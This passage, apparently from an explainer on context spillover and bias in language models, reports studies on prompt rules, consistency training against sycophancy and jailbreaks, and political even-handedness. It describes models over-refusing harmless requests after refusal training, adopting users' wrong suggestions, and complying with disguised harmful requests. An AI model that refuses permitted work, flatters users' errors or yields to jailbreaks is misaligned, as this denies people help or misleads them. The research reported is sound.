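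Four models were already above the threshold at turn 1, before any shopping questions, and two of those had dropped below it by turn 10. Only Qwen got steadily worse, so the length of the conversation wasn't the main problem. However, the persona stayed in the system prompt throughout, so the test doesn't show how quickly a stance from an earlier turn would fade.

Much of the instruction's benefit came from its second sentence. In a separate test on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, the two sentences together removed most of the unwanted effect and kept most of the intended one in 23 of 31 cases. The default preference alone did so in 14 cases, the limit alone in 13, and a bare prohibition in only five. Telling a model to disregard a trait seems to be less effective because it doesn't give the model something else to base the choice on.

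An explicit rule helps a great deal. In another test, Ren and colleagues told five open models which of two traits should decide each question. Changing the other trait moved the choice by at most 0.003 on average in the simpler version of the task and 0.1 in the harder one. For résumés, this suggests giving the model a list of qualifications and weights, not just a request to ignore politics. But the rule in the experiment always pointed to one answer, and a scoring guide can't do that when two applicants meet it equally well. A stance probably matters most in those cases.

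### Training models to ignore irrelevant cues

Developers can also change the model itself through *consistency training*, which teaches it to give the same answer with and without a cue that shouldn't matter. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answers to ordinary questions, then trained it to give those same answers when the user suggested a wrong answer. Afterwards, Gemma 3 27B avoided the suggested answer 79.5% of the time, up from 67.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 89.2% of the time, up from 86.0%. Each model's accuracy on questions without a suggestion changed by about one percentage point. Training the models' activations to match, instead of their answers, worked about as well on this problem.

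Training on recorded answers can make a model memorise the examples. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, had the model write a new answer to the question with the cue at each step. A frozen copy, which saw the question without the cue, then scored every token. Training reduces the difference

δ = log P(token | question with cue) − log P_frozen(token | question without cue)

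where both probabilities also depend on the answer so far. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.8 because of the user's hint and the frozen copy gives it 0.2, δ is log 4, or about 1.39, and training makes that token less likely. Across three models, the share of answers that adopted the user's wrong suggestion fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for the older method. The older method also cost one model 28 points on a mathematics test, a loss that the new one largely avoided.

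The cues in both studies were suggested answers to exam questions, not political stances. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) did train a model on political topics, but for a different kind of consistency. They rewarded Qwen3-14B for treating matching left-wing and right-wing topics alike, for example when criticising socialism and capitalism. Its score for even-handed rhetoric rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. The model also came to value people of different political orientations more equally in a task outside the training, where it had to weigh outcomes for different groups. That is encouraging for hiring, but Phan and colleagues didn't test whether one political essay affects the next task.

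A developer could combine the two approaches by training a model to give a résumé the same score after a left-wing essay, after a right-wing essay and with no essay. The scores would be consistent but not necessarily fair, because the training would preserve any bias the model already shows without an essay.

Changing a model's internals without retraining has its own limits. Blocking attention to a persona also weakened the persona's intended effect. The activation edits reduced racial and gender bias in hiring, but they did not address bias from a stance in earlier text.

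### What a model should still remember

A model that ignored everything before the latest message would have no spillover, but it would be a poor assistant because it would also ignore earlier requirements, such as that the accountant has to speak German or that the user wants short answers. Training can accidentally push a model in this direction. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to refuse harmful requests however users disguised them, its compliance with one set of such requests fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the share it answered of a set of harmless requests that looked harmful also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%. The researchers expect that adding harmless examples to the training would fix this, though they didn't try it.

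PersistBench avoids the same problem by including memories that a good answer should use, so a model can't pass by ignoring all of them. A political version could include both the accountant's job, where the user's politics shouldn't affect the score, and the party press officer's job, where political fit may matter.
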